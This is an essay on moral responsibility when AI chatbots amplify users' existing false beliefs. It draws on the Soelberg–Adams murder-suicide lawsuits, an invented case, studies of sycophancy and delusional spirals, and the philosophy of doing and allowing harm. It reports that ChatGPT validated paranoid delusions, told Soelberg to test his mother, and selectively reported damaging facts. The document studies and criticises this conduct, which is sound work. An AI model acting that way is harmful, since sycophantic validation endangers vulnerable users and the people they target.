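# Moral responsibility when an AI amplifies ideas users already hold

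## What it means for an AI to amplify a user's belief

An AI amplifies a user's false or dangerous belief when its agreement makes the user surer of that belief, adds detail to it, or brings the user closer to acting on it. Chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT can do this because they tend to agree with their users. Amplification differs from introduction, in which the AI gives a user a new belief. It makes blame hard to place because a user who does harm by acting on his own idea looks like the obvious culprit, but a company built and sold the chatbot that kept agreeing with him. Courts are now facing versions of this problem. By September 2026, OpenAI faced more than 50 lawsuits over consumer harm and wrongful deaths, 30 of them over its alleged role in one school shooting, as Dupré (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Now Facing Over 50 Consumer Harm and Wrongful Death Lawsuits*.

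### The deaths of Suzanne Adams and Stein-Erik Soelberg

On 5 August 2025, police making a welfare check in Greenwich, Connecticut, found Suzanne Adams, 83, and her son Stein-Erik Soelberg, 56, dead in the house they shared. The medical examiner ruled her death a homicide, from a blunt head injury and neck compression, and his a suicide (Greenwich Free Press, *CT Office of Chief Medical Examiner*). Police said Soelberg, a former technology worker, beat and strangled his mother and then killed himself (Collins, O'Brien and Ortutay, 2025, *OpenAI, Microsoft face wrongful death lawsuit over ‘paranoid delusions’*).

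The official findings stop there, and what is publicly known of ChatGPT's part comes mostly from Soelberg himself, who posted videos of his screen as he scrolled through his conversations. The fullest account is The Wall Street Journal's *A Troubled Man, His Chatbot and a Murder-Suicide in Old Greenwich* (2025), for which reporters reviewed nearly 23 hours of these videos and 72 pages of police reports. They did not have the complete chat log, and Soelberg chose what to post, so the videos probably favour replies he liked. In them, ChatGPT almost always agreed with him. When he wrote that his mother and a friend of hers had put a psychedelic drug in the air vents of his car, ChatGPT replied that this was serious and "I believe you". When he asked for an assessment of his mental state, it gave him a "clinical cognitive profile" that put his risk of delusion near zero.

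Both estates sued in December 2025, and both suits are pending. Adams's estate alleges that ChatGPT intensified her son's delusions and helped direct them at her. Soelberg's own estate goes further, alleging that ChatGPT began by confirming his suspicions and soon supplied new delusions, according to its lawyers' account in Hagens Berman's *Lawsuit Filed Against OpenAI Following Murder-Suicide in Connecticut*. In its statement on the Adams suit, OpenAI called the events heartbreaking and described its work on recognising distress and steering people towards real-world support, but did not address the merits.

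OpenAI had earlier told the Journal that ChatGPT encouraged Soelberg to contact outside professionals. Adams's estate alleges that ChatGPT never suggested a mental health professional. Both statements could be true. The suggestion the Journal found in the public chats was to contact emergency services about the supposed poisoning, and a person can give that advice while believing the poisoning is real. Collins and colleagues noted that the public chats also contain no discussion of Soelberg killing himself or his mother. The estate says OpenAI has declined to hand over the full chat history.

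The case is hard because Soelberg seems to have held the suspicion already. Police reports going back to late 2018, the year he divorced and moved in with his mother, describe heavy drinking, suicide threats and suicide attempts. In December 2024 he told a childhood friend that he had a connection to the divine, about five months before his chats took a turn for the worse, by the Journal's dating. Even the complaint on behalf of his mother's estate implies that the delusions started with him. It alleges that ChatGPT "eagerly accepted every seed of Stein-Erik's delusional thinking", as quoted in Courthouse News' *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT*. In Dupré's *OpenAI Sued for Causing Murder-Suicide*, his son Erik says Soelberg went from "a little paranoid and an odd guy" to a man convinced of crazy thoughts because of what he had discussed with ChatGPT.

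Soelberg was already posting comparisons of chatbots in October 2024, so the December conversation with his friend does not show how he thought before he used them. A feeling of divine connection is also very different from the belief that one's mother is a spy. Blame depends most on when he first suspected his mother and whether he or ChatGPT raised the suspicion first, which the published chats do not show.

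### Five things a system can do with a belief

"Agreeing with the user" is too broad a label for five behaviors that deserve different verdicts. An AI system can *introduce* a belief, such as a suspicion the user didn't have before. It can *repeat* a belief without adding anything, as a summary does. It can *raise confidence* in a belief by vouching for it. It can *extend* a belief with a new detail, target or next step. Or it can *leave a belief unchallenged* by doing what the user asked without correcting the false premise.

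An AI amplifies a user's belief almost by definition when it extends the belief or raises the user's confidence in it. Repeating the belief or leaving it unchallenged amplifies it only if this makes the user surer or readier to act, which it sometimes might. A belief can look better founded when the AI restates it in tidy paragraphs than it did in the user's head. Soelberg also appears to have used ChatGPT's memory feature, which carries details from one conversation into later ones, so he did not have to start his story again each time and ChatGPT already had details of it.

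It can be hard to tell whether a system has extended a user's belief or introduced a new one. Suppose a man who suspects his neighbours reads a chatbot's claim that his mother is in league with them, and believes it. One workable test is whether he would have dismissed the claim without his earlier suspicion. If so, the system extended his belief; otherwise, it introduced a new one. Some cases will stay unclear under this test. The label matters less than noticing that the belief has a new target, because that person may get hurt. The Greenwich Free Press' *Lawsuit Alleges ChatGPT Intensified Old Greenwich Man’s Delusions* reports that Adams's estate alleges ChatGPT picked out several such people besides her, including a delivery driver, police officers and a woman who had gone on one date with Soelberg.

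Real conversations mix the five, often within a couple of sentences. In July 2025 Soelberg took the new packaging on a bottle of vodka as a sign that someone was trying to kill him. He conceded that this sounded like exaggeration and asked to be told if he was crazy. The chatbot replied that he was not, that "your vigilance here is fully justified", and that the bottle fitted a "covert, plausible-deniability style kill attempt". Soelberg already had the suspicion, but the reply raised his confidence in it, added a theory of the method, and did not question the premise even though he had invited a challenge.

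A worse case involved the printer Soelberg shared with his mother, which he suspected because it blinked when he walked past. ChatGPT told him to unplug it, move it to another room, watch how his mother reacted, and write down the time and her words if she lost her temper. She got angry when he shut it off, and ChatGPT then called her anger "disproportionate and aligned with someone protecting a surveillance asset". Soelberg's suspicion had been about a machine, but ChatGPT gave him an experiment to run on his mother and then treated her ordinary annoyance as evidence against her.

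### An invented case: Martin and Neil

The Soelberg record is too patchy to show what each of the five does by itself, so a case in which everything else stays fixed is useful. Martin and his brother Neil share a bank account for the upkeep of their late father's house. Martin half suspects that Neil is stealing from it. He talks to a chatbot about this for six weeks, then drives to Neil's house and breaks his jaw. Neil stole nothing, and the withdrawals paid for a roof. Neither Martin nor the chatbot ever mentions violence in their conversations.

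| What the chatbot does | What Martin brings | What he gets back |
|---|---|---|
| Introduces | Bank statements and a question about budgeting, with no suspicion of anyone | A remark that the withdrawals look like theft and that Neil has access to the account |
| Repeats | His half-suspicion of Neil | A neat summary of that suspicion, every time he returns to it |
| Raises confidence | The same half-suspicion | Assurance that his instincts are good and he is almost certainly right, with no new fact or argument |
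| Extends | The same half-suspicion | A theory of how Neil hides the money, the idea that Neil's wife is helping, and advice to confront him alone |
| Leaves unchallenged | The same half-suspicion, in passing, with a request for a letter demanding repayment | A well-written letter and not a word about whether Neil took anything |

Introducing a belief may do less harm than amplifying one, although it looks like the worst of these because the trouble starts with the chatbot. Suppose a chatbot mentions theft once, as one of four possible explanations, and never returns to it. It has introduced a belief, but it has plausibly done less harm than a chatbot that spends six weeks adding accomplices to a suspicion Martin already had. Where a belief came from is a separate matter from how much a system did with it, so if we judge only by origin, we will excuse the system that contributed more.

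The case of the letter suggests the opposite conclusion. A solicitor's clerk might type the same letter and think nothing of it. If the chatbot did wrong there, it was by staying quiet, and one would need to explain why it owed Martin or Neil anything more. The example also leaves open whether Martin would have hit Neil without a chatbot. Readers who think he obviously would have will judge all five variants differently from readers who think he obviously would not.

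### Sycophancy and where it comes from

The tendency behind amplification is usually called sycophancy, which means agreeing with, praising or validating a user beyond what the evidence supports. *Alignment Without Understanding* (Du, Xie and colleagues, 2025) divides sycophancy by whether the system is endorsing a factual claim, a judgement or a feeling. With Martin, the system would be endorsing the claim that Neil took the money, the judgement that Martin reads people well, or his feeling of betrayal. Endorsing the feeling can be harmless, even kind, until it is used to support the claim that Neil took the money.

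Du and colleagues also distinguish chatbots from human flatterers. A courtier wants something and often speaks first, steering the conversation towards topics on which he can offer praise. They argue that sycophancy in current systems is mostly reactive and appears after the user has made a view clear. If so, a sycophantic system will amplify users' ideas far more often than it introduces new ones, at least early on. They add that a language model may begin with a counter-argument and then give in when the user pushes back. A sensible answer to Martin on the first evening is therefore weak evidence of how the chatbot will answer him in week five.

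Training explains a good part of this. Developers first train a language model to predict the next word across a vast body of text, then train it further on examples of good conversational behaviour. In a later stage, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people choose between two replies, and the training adjusts the model to produce more replies like the ones they prefer. Tuor (2026) argues in *Dead Cognitions* that this rewards the impression of helpfulness a reply leaves in the few seconds a rater gives it. For example, one reply to a muddled question might point out that the user has confused two issues, while another congratulates him on touching an important tension. Tuor expects raters to prefer the second almost every time, but he gives no figures, and his essay, which he wrote with the AI system Claude, is a polemic. The underlying finding, which he credits to Mrinank Sharma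 and colleagues, is firmer. They showed in 2024 that sycophancy is a general behaviour of models trained this way, and that human preference for agreeable answers drives it.

This process can produce a sycophantic model even if nobody at the company wants one. Du and colleagues describe sycophancy as emerging from training data, optimisation objectives and design choices, without any intention on the system's part. People still choose the objectives and the design, so human decisions contribute to the result. Customers, like raters, also push companies towards sycophantic models. In August 2025 OpenAI released GPT-5, which it said it had designed to be less sycophantic. Users attached to the older GPT-4o, the model Soelberg had used, complained, and within two days OpenAI brought it back for paying subscribers, The Wall Street Journal reported.

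It can be hard to tell whether a belief was "already" the user's, because these systems also tend to do the thinking and then give the user credit for it, which Tuor calls attribution laundering. Soelberg once uploaded a receipt from a Chinese restaurant and asked for a scan for hidden messages. The reply opened with "Great eye" and purported to find references to his mother, an ex-girlfriend, intelligence agencies and a demonic symbol. Soelberg supplied the request and the expectation that something was there, but the system produced the findings and complimented him as if they were his. After months of this, a user may sincerely report that he worked it all out himself, and so may everyone who heard it from him. Only the chat log can reliably show who raised an idea first, which is part of why the dispute over Soelberg's full history matters.

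### Three senses of responsibility

The question "Was ChatGPT responsible for Adams's death?" can mean at least three things. Causal responsibility means having contributed to an outcome, whether or not one is to blame. Moral responsibility means being open to blame or praise for the outcome, which usually requires some control over it and some ability to foresee it. Liability is a legal obligation to answer for harm, usually by paying damages.

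Contributing to a harm, deserving blame for it and being legally liable for it are different things. Neil's bank contributed to his broken jaw by printing the withdrawals without stating what they were for, but nobody would blame the bank. A manufacturer can owe damages for a dangerous defect however careful it was. Lawyers call this strict liability, and both estates plead it against OpenAI. A friend who hears Martin say he is going over to sort Neil out, and shrugs, deserves some blame, though in most of the United States he would legally owe Neil nothing. So proof that ChatGPT's replies contributed to a killing would not be enough to show that anyone at OpenAI did wrong, and neither would a verdict against the company.

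Blame for past harm also differs from a duty to prevent future harm. Adams's estate is seeking both money for past harm and an order requiring OpenAI to install safeguards. OpenAI's public statement addressed only future harm, by listing improvements. A company could consistently accept a duty to do better while denying that it did wrong, because the first case of its kind may be hard to foresee even if later cases are not. But fixing the fault doesn't settle the company's responsibility for harm it did before the fix.

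The candidates for responsibility are the user, the company, the system and the bystanders. The user is the most direct cause because he struck the blows. His share of the blame depends on how much control his illness left him, and Soelberg is dead, so he can have no future duties. The company trains the system and offers it to the public, but it is made up of many people and may have partners. Adams's estate has also sued OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman; twenty unnamed employees and investors; and Microsoft. It alleges that Microsoft signed off on a riskier ChatGPT model in 2024 even though it knew OpenAI had cut safety testing short. The system is plainly a candidate for causal responsibility, since the argument is about its replies. Whether it can deserve blame is a much stranger question, and it has no money to pay damages.

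A conversation with a chatbot usually has no bystanders. Du and colleagues point out that people often flatter each other in front of others, who may mock the flattery, while an AI system flatters one person in private. Soelberg was an exception because he shared his chats publicly. He posted more than 60 videos in July 2025 alone, most of them showing his chats. People around him had called the police about him over the years, most recently in March. When he told a childhood friend that he had a connection to the divine, the friend said he could not buy into it, and Soelberg told him they could no longer be friends. Adams told friends that she wanted her son to move out. According to her estate, she never used ChatGPT and did not know that its replies to him portrayed her as a threat.

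## How agreement strengthens a belief, and how much an AI adds

Suppose Martin initially thinks there is a 10% chance that Neil is stealing. He mentions his suspicion to the chatbot on five evenings, and it agrees every time. Martin treats each reply as the view of a sensible outsider and doubles the odds he gives to theft. Those odds start at 1 to 9, and after five doublings they are 32 to 9, a probability of about 78%. Martin now thinks theft is likely, although he has learned nothing new about the account.

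Martin's arithmetic is right, but he should not have doubled the odds. Agreement justifies doubling only if the chatbot is twice as likely to agree when Neil is guilty as when he is innocent. If it would have agreed regardless, its replies are no evidence of guilt, and Martin should still put the probability at 10%. Many real cases probably fall in between. If a chatbot always agrees with a true suspicion and agrees with a false one four times out of five, each agreement multiplies the odds by 1.25, and five raise the probability to about 25%. Even that is too high if all five replies rest on the same bank statements, because repeating the question adds little new evidence.

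To judge how much the chatbot's agreement should strengthen his suspicion, Martin would need to know what the chatbot would have told someone who trusted Neil, and he never sees that conversation. He could open a new chat and defend his brother, but people rarely test their suspicions that way.

### A formal model of the spiral

Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, built a mathematical version of this problem and simulated it. Their user is an ideal reasoner who updates by Bayes' rule, the formula behind the sum above. The only thing the user gets wrong, at first, is to assume that the chatbot is impartial. Their example is about vaccine safety, but Martin's question works as well. Either Neil is stealing or he isn't, and in fact he isn't. Each round of conversation has four steps:

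1. Martin voices an opinion, chosen at random in proportion to his belief. If he is 70% sure of theft, he voices suspicion seven times in ten.
2. The chatbot privately draws two facts that bear on the question. Each is a weak clue, which points to the truth three times in five and away from it two times in five.
3. The chatbot chooses a reply. Some of the time it is sycophantic, and reports whatever will most raise Martin's belief in the opinion he just voiced, even if it has to make something up. The rest of the time it picks one of the two facts at random and reports it truthfully.
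4. Martin updates his belief as if the reply were impartial, and the next round begins.

With these numbers, each reply multiplies or divides the odds of theft by 1.5. Martin starts at 50%, so he becomes more than 99% sure of theft after twelve more replies pointing to guilt than to innocence. Chandra and colleagues call this a catastrophic spiral, because someone that sure might act on the belief. They ran 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each level of sycophancy, from never to always.

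Users almost never spiralled with an impartial chatbot, but half of them did with one that was always sycophantic. Even when only one reply in ten was sycophantic, the rate was significantly higher than with the impartial chatbot. The paper cites a rough estimate, from tests of leading models in 2025, that real chatbots are sycophantic 50% to 70% of the time. The simulated chatbot does not aim to convince anyone that Neil is a thief. If Martin had happened to voice trust in his brother on the first few evenings, it would have strengthened that trust instead.

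Chandra and colleagues also simulated a chatbot that made up random facts regardless of the user's opinion. It misled some users too, but fewer than the sycophantic chatbot did at every level tested above zero. So agreement does damage beyond that of false information alone.

When the researchers barred the sycophantic chatbot from stating falsehoods, so that it could only choose between its two true facts, users spiralled less often, but the rate still rose with sycophancy. This is because the chatbot could still select which fact to report. Neil is innocent, so a fact picked at random points to theft 40% of the time. A chatbot that looks through both facts for one that supports the suspicion fails only when both point to innocence, which happens 36% of the time, so it has a true and damaging fact to report in the other 64% of rounds. It can mention the large withdrawal in March, for example,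 and leave out the roofer's invoice. Once Martin voices suspicion most evenings, most of the true facts he hears from a fully sycophantic chatbot count against his brother.

Warning the user helps more, but it doesn't eliminate the problem either. In this version, Martin knows exactly how a sycophantic chatbot picks its replies but not how often it is being sycophantic, so he estimates that along with the chance of theft. Catastrophic spirals became much rarer, but when between 10% and 50% of replies were sycophantic, they still happened significantly more often than with an impartial chatbot. At higher rates of sycophancy, they became rarer again because constant agreement is easy to spot and the user stops listening.

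At moderate rates of sycophancy, agreement is ambiguous because an honest chatbot would also agree with Martin if he were right. The surer he becomes of theft, the more the agreement looks like honesty. Chandra and colleagues compare this to a known result in economics, in which a prosecutor who chooses what to investigate can win convictions more often even though the judge knows the strategy. When they combined the two remedies, a truthful chatbot and a warning to users, the rate stayed above the baseline when at least a fifth of replies were sycophantic. Warned users did worse with the truthful chatbot than with the one that made things up, probably because selective truths are harder to detect.

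The paper treats its ideal reasoner as an upper limit on how well real people could resist. This is doubtful, because a stubborn man who ignores everything a chatbot tells him reasons poorly but is safe from it. The simulated user also hears from nobody else for a hundred rounds, whereas Martin could ring the roofer. The model does show that a person can spiral without being stupid, lazy or ill, but we cannot use it to determine how often this happens or whether any particular user went wrong this way.

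### Experiments on people

Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, tested a similar idea on 557 people. They adapted a classic puzzle in which players try to work out the rule behind the numbers 2-4-6. The rule here was only that all three numbers are even, though a natural guess is "numbers going up by two". In each of three rounds, participants stated a guess and rated from 0 to 100 how likely it was to be right. Between rounds, a chatbot running on OpenAI's GPT-5.1 gave them a new sequence. The groups differed only in the chatbot's instructions.

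| Instructions to the chatbot | Participants who found the rule | Average change in confidence, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Give random even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| Give sequences that break the participant's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| Give sequences that fit the participant's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| Run the game, with no instructions on choosing sequences | 5.9% | +5.4 |

For someone who guessed "going up by two", 8-10-12 fits the guess and 2-8-14 breaks it. In the instructed groups, every sequence was meant to obey the true rule, so the experiment is close to a real-life version of the truthful sycophant. People using the ordinary chatbot did about as badly as those whose chatbot was told to confirm their guesses. A fifth group used a chatbot told to praise them but given no instructions about sequences, and 11.8% of them found the rule. The choice of examples may therefore matter more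 than a flattering tone, though with about a hundred people per group, the difference could be due to chance.

The experiment has weaknesses. The gap in discovery between the group whose guesses the chatbot confirmed and the group whose guesses it contradicted was not statistically significant, although the gap in confidence was large. More people in the random group dropped out before giving a final rating. The task was also a five-minute number puzzle, so participants had no existing grievance connected to it.

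Even a clean result of this kind gives limited information about any one person. About 941 of every 1,000 people given the ordinary chatbot would miss the rule, compared with about 705 of every 1,000 given random numbers. Taking these percentages at face value, a person who failed with the ordinary chatbot had only a 25% to 31% chance of finding the rule if he had been given random numbers instead. The chatbot clearly made the group do worse, but most of the people who failed with it would also have failed with random numbers.

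Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied quarrels between people in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, published in Science. These quarrels are closer to Martin's case than a number puzzle is, because they involve a second person, as Martin's does with Neil. The researchers first measured how often eleven AI models endorsed what a user had done or planned to do. The headline result is that the models did so 49% more often than humans, which seems to mean percentage points. On general advice questions, humans endorsed the user's action 39% of the time, and the models' rate was on average 48 points higher.

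The researchers also used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. They picked only posts on which the forum had ruled against the writer, so the human endorsement rate was zero. The models sided with the writer on 51% of them. On a third set of statements, describing harmful acts such as forging a supervisor's signature, the models endorsed the act 47% of the time.

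Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In the most realistic one, 800 participants recalled a real conflict and discussed it for eight turns with a chatbot that either endorsed their behaviour or disapproved of it. Those whose behaviour was endorsed rated themselves about a point higher on a seven-point scale of how right they were, and about half a point lower on willingness to make amends. They also trusted the chatbot more and were more inclined to use it again. The endorsing replies were less likely to mention the other person's point of view. Martin could therefore go six weeks without anyone asking what Neil might say about the withdrawals.

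In another experiment, the researchers told some participants that the reply came from a person and others that it came from an AI. Those told it came from a person rated the advice more highly, but the label made no significant difference to how far the reply moved participants' judgement of the dispute.

None of this research followed participants for weeks, and it measured ratings and stated intentions. It also had no neutral chatbot for comparison, because participants tended to read neutral replies as mild approval. The one-point gap may therefore reflect both endorsement making people surer of themselves and criticism making them less sure.

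### What real conversations show

Anthropic, which makes Claude, has better data than most outsiders on how often chatbots distort beliefs in ordinary use, something experiments can't measure. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used an automated system to classify 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025. About one in 1,300 (0.076%) had severe potential to distort the user's view of reality, for example because Claude confirmed a delusion. At a hundred million conversations a day, that rate would mean about 76,000 such conversations.

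In 0.048% of conversations, the user showed signs of having adopted a distorted belief. Some of these users sent confrontational messages or ended relationships, and most expressed continued belief rather than regret. This group includes conversations with moderate as well as severe potential for distortion.

Sharma and colleagues found that the distortion most often arose when the AI sycophantically validated what the user already thought, and that outright fabrication was rare. The most common subject was what other people were thinking or feeling, which is also what Martin wants to know about Neil. So in this sample, amplifying users' existing ideas was a bigger problem than introducing new ones.

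The true rates could be higher or lower than the study's estimates. The study looked at conversations one at a time, so it would miss a suspicion that grew over six weeks of separate chats, and it could detect a belief only if the user revealed it. It could also overcount, because a user who thanks Claude for opening his eyes may have been just as convinced the day before. Another Claude model classified the conversations, and its ratings were within one level of a human's more than 95% of the time, which is a fairly loose test on a four-level scale.

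Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, studied 19 extreme cases, people whose chatbot use had gone badly wrong. The users or their families supplied the logs, which contained 391,562 messages, and a language model labelled the messages. The paper gives the share of chatbot messages showing sycophancy as more than 70% in one place and more than 80% in another. In over a third of their messages, the chatbots told users that they or their ideas had grand significance.

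Moore and colleagues found and checked 82 messages in which users expressed violent thoughts. The chatbot discouraged violence in about a sixth of these cases. The paper gives two inconsistent figures for how often it encouraged violence, a third and 17%. Either figure is alarming, but neither estimates the rate among ordinary users, because the researchers recruited people who reported harm and excluded logs with no sign of delusion. The logs show what happens during a spiral, but not how many people had similar conversations and came to no harm.

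All these results concern models from 2025 or earlier. Cheng and colleagues tested GPT-4o and versions of Claude, Gemini, Llama, Qwen, DeepSeek and Mistral. Most of the conversations that Moore and colleagues could match to a model used GPT-4o, and about 60% of those in the Anthropic study used Claude Sonnet 4.5. The studies therefore don't show how strongly the models of late 2026 amplify beliefs.

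Newer models may not have fixed the problem. Moore and colleagues still found sycophancy and delusional content in the GPT-5 conversations, though they had too few to compare the two models properly. In feedback that users sent Anthropic between late 2024 and late 2025, conversations with moderate or severe potential for distorting beliefs, values or actions became more common. The increase could reflect a change in who sends feedback rather than in the models.

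### A feedback loop or a shared delusion

Martin and the chatbot influence each other. Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2026), in *Technological folie à deux*, call the resulting loop bidirectional belief amplification. People like to hear their beliefs confirmed and readily treat a fluent chatbot as a companion. Chatbots tend to validate users and adapt to what they reveal. The user voices a fear, the chatbot affirms it, and the user returns with a stronger version, which becomes part of the text the chatbot uses to produce its next reply. The paper's title refers to a psychiatric condition in which two people share a delusion and reinforce it in each other.

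As a first test, the researchers had two copies of GPT-4o-mini talk to each other about a worrying event at work, one playing a user and the other a chatbot. Over 300 simulated conversations, paranoia on each side raised paranoia on the other. This shows that the model adapts to paranoia in the text it receives. It shows much less about people, because no people took part and the researchers had instructed some of the simulated chatbots to reinforce paranoia.

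*The Dynamics of Delusion* (Mehta, Moore and colleagues, 2026) tested whether chatbots influence users' delusions. A sceptic could argue that they don't, and that chatbots may simply be the latest thing deluded people build into their delusions, as they have long done with radio and television. The study used logs from 19 people, apparently the same ones. The researchers labelled each message as endorsing a delusion or not, then tested whether earlier messages from the user and the chatbot helped predict later ones. Their statistical model fitted the data far better when it included chatbots' influence on users.

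A user's delusional message had an immediate effect on the chatbot over four times as strong as the chatbot's effect on the user, but it faded faster. The chatbot's effect on the user also lost half its strength in less than one turn, but it built up because the chatbot kept giving delusional replies.

On average, the strongest influence was that of the chatbot's earlier messages on its later ones. Mehta and colleagues compare the chatbot to a flywheel, which keeps turning after someone has set it going. If they are right, a user can start a delusion and the chatbot can then do much to sustain it. That matters for blame because the company has far more control than the user over how readily a chatbot abandons its earlier mistakes.

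This is still only a prediction, which can mislead about causes. If Martin gets more agitated through the week because he is sleeping badly, his messages and the chatbot's may both grow wilder even though the replies didn't cause his decline. The researchers acknowledge this, and note that an experiment that deliberately induced delusions would be unethical. They also studied only people who had spiralled, and did not measure what happened when a chatbot corrected someone.

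The philosopher Lucy Osler gives a different account in *Hallucinating with AI*. She starts from the theory of distributed cognition, which holds that some thinking takes place across a person and their tools, as when someone with a failing memory relies on a notebook. People now use chatbots to remember, to reason and to tell the story of their own lives. On her view, a delusion can also be distributed, growing within a process that includes both the user and the chatbot. The chatbot may introduce its own errors or sustain and elaborate the user's. It is also more seductive than a notebook because it can tell Martin that he is right and seems like another person who shares his view of the world.

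The two accounts differ on whether it makes sense to divide the cause of a delusion between the user and the AI. If the two parties form a loop, one can ask how much each pushed the other, as Mehta and colleagues try to do. If the delusion belongs to a single process, there may be no good answer to how much of it was Soelberg's and how much was ChatGPT's. A company can still be at fault for supplying a bad component of someone's thinking, even if we can't say what percentage of a belief came from it.

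One objection to both accounts is that they focus too narrowly on beliefs. Martin might be just as suspicious of Neil after six weeks as at the start, but now spend three hours a night thinking about his suspicions and no longer see the friends who would have calmed him down. Chandra and colleagues acknowledge that their model leaves out this sort of withdrawal and overuse. Moore and colleagues found that conversations continued for more than twice as long on average after either the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest, and how long someone talks to a chatbot reflects attachment as much as belief.

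The objection is strong against the mathematical model. It is weaker against Dohnány and colleagues, who include emotional attachment and isolation in their loop, and against Osler, who stresses the chatbot's role as a companion. But it means a chatbot could bring a user closer to violence without changing his stated beliefs, and a study that measures only confidence would not detect this.

### What would have happened without the AI

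Saying that a chatbot made things worse requires a comparison with what would have happened without it, called the counterfactual baseline. Ben Tappin argues in *Are AI Chatbots Harmful or Beneficial?* that much of the debate ignores this baseline. The same drug can look good against a placebo and useless against the treatment patients would otherwise have had. A chatbot's effect likewise depends on what it replaced, so a different baseline can turn a harm into a benefit.

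Tappin's main example is the Science study. The humans in its comparison of endorsement rates were mostly strangers on the internet or advice columnists. In one of its experiments, the researchers instructed the non-sycophantic chatbot to regard the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". Without a sycophantic chatbot, most people with a grievance would instead have gone to a spouse, friend or colleague, who hears only one side and wants to be kind. Such a confidant may agree as much as a sycophantic chatbot, or more. Tappin says only that the study can't rule this out.

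He finds the same pattern elsewhere. In one experiment on loneliness, fifteen minutes with GPT-3 helped about as much as fifteen minutes with an anonymous stranger online, while watching YouTube or sitting alone didn't help. In another, people who used ChatGPT to look into crime rates and vaccine safety ended up better informed than people who did no research, but no better informed than people who searched the internet. To know whether chatbots harm people overall, we would need to know what they replace, and for whom. The alternatives may keep changing, since the friend Martin would have phoned might now be busy talking to a chatbot.

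Tappin is right about this, and one result from Cheng and colleagues supports him. An endorsing reply moved people just as much when they thought a human wrote it, which suggests that agreement from a machine has no special effect. But the experiment compared single replies. A friend might agree with Martin once over dinner, while a chatbot can do it every night for six weeks. A friend may also know Neil, have heard about the roof, get bored, or refuse to play along, as Soelberg's childhood friend did. That friend is only one case, but answering Tappin's question requires this kind of evidence.

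The right baseline also depends on what we want to know. To judge whether society is better off with chatbots, we should compare them with whatever people would otherwise do, as Tappin says. To judge whether Martin would have hit Neil anyway, we should consider only Martin's own alternatives, not the average person's. If we want to know what difference the company's design made, the best comparison is the same chatbot built to agree less. The experiments by Cheng and colleagues come close to that, but their alternative was built to disapprove.

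Even if Martin's friend would have egged him on just as much, that therefore doesn't settle the question of blame. The chatbot may have made no difference to Neil's injury, but it still encouraged Martin, and a harm can have several causes, each of which would have been enough. The same difficulty can arise in law. The European Union's AI Act bans manipulative AI techniques that lead people into harmful decisions they would not otherwise have made, but Tappin could not find, in the Act or its guidelines, what "otherwise" refers to.

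Nobody can observe how a particular user would have responded to a less agreeable chatbot. Even with Soelberg's full chat log, investigators could only feed his messages to such a chatbot and read its answers. After the first answer that differed from the original, he might have replied differently, and the log would not contain those replies.

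## Causing, enabling and allowing harm

Even if we knew that Martin would never have hurt Neil without the chatbot, we still wouldn't know how much to blame the company, because there are several ways to make a difference to an injury and they may not all count equally. The leaking roof also made a difference, since without it there would have been no withdrawals for Martin to brood over.

Moral philosophers usually begin with the difference between doing harm and allowing it. Fiona Woollard, in *The Doctrine of Doing and Allowing I*, illustrates it with a mountain rescue worker who is driving two badly injured men to hospital. On the way she sees a third man, Charlie, stuck in the path of a rolling boulder. If she stops to save him, the other two will die. Intuitively, it is permissible for her to drive on. In a second version, the boulder is blocking the road, and she can get through only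 by pushing it down onto Charlie. Intuitively, this is not permissible, even though the choice is still between one death and two.

According to the doctrine of doing and allowing, the two cases differ because doing harm is harder to justify than merely allowing it. The doctrine leaves open how bad an unjustified act is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* explains that Warren Quinn, one of the doctrine's defenders, thought an unjustified killing and an unjustified letting die could be equally bad. So a company that had only allowed its users to do harm would still need a justification, though a weaker one could be enough.

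Philippa Foot, whose 1967 article began the modern debate, distinguished doing harm from allowing it by a person's role in the sequence of events that leads to the harm. She came to hold that a person does harm by starting the sequence or by *sustaining* it when it would otherwise have stopped. In her view, a person allows harm by *enabling* the sequence, which means removing something that would have stopped it, or by simply failing to stop it.

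Amplification is hard to classify under Foot's distinction between doing and allowing harm. When the chatbot assures Martin that his instincts are good, it arguably sustains his suspicion, which would be doing harm. But it also removes the doubts that were holding him back, which is enabling, and Foot would call that allowing harm. Woollard objects that Foot never explained how to tell sustaining from enabling, and whether a reply like this one does harm or allows it depends on that difference.

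### Four carts and a third category

Much of the debate uses four simple cases in which a cart rolls down a hill and injures Tom, who is sitting at the bottom.

- **Push:** The cart is standing still. John pushes it down the hill.
- **Stayback:** The cart is already rolling. John could stop it by putting a rock in its way, but he doesn't.
- **Interpose:** The cart starts rolling by accident. Tom could get out of the way, but John puts down a rock that blocks his escape.
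- **Remove:** The cart is rolling towards a rock that would stop it. John takes the rock away.

Philosophers agree that John does harm in Push and allows it in Stayback, but they disagree about Interpose and Remove. Those who stress that John acted, such as Quinn and Jonathan Bennett, would say that he does harm in both. Foot would say that in Remove he merely allows a sequence he didn't start to run its course. Barry, Lindauer and Øverland argue in *Doing, Allowing, and Enabling Harm* that both sides use too few categories. They think John *enables* harm in Interpose and Remove, which is neither doing nor allowing it.

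Christian Barry and Gerhard Øverland later developed this view in a book on global poverty. They define the three categories by two conditions. There is a *relevant action* if the answer to "How was John relevant to Tom's injury?" refers to something John did. There is a *complete causal process* if an intact sequence links that action to the injury. Push meets both conditions, Stayback meets neither, and Remove meets only the first, because John took the rock away but no complete process runs from him through the cart to Tom.

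Whether the second condition is met can depend on small details. Barry and Øverland also discuss a cart held still at the top of the hill by a rock against its wheel. If John removes that rock, they say, he does harm, because he releases the energy stored in the cart. So it matters whether the cart was already moving when John removed the rock. It would be very hard to tell whether Martin's anger, like the cart, was at rest or already moving when the chatbot talked him out of his doubts.

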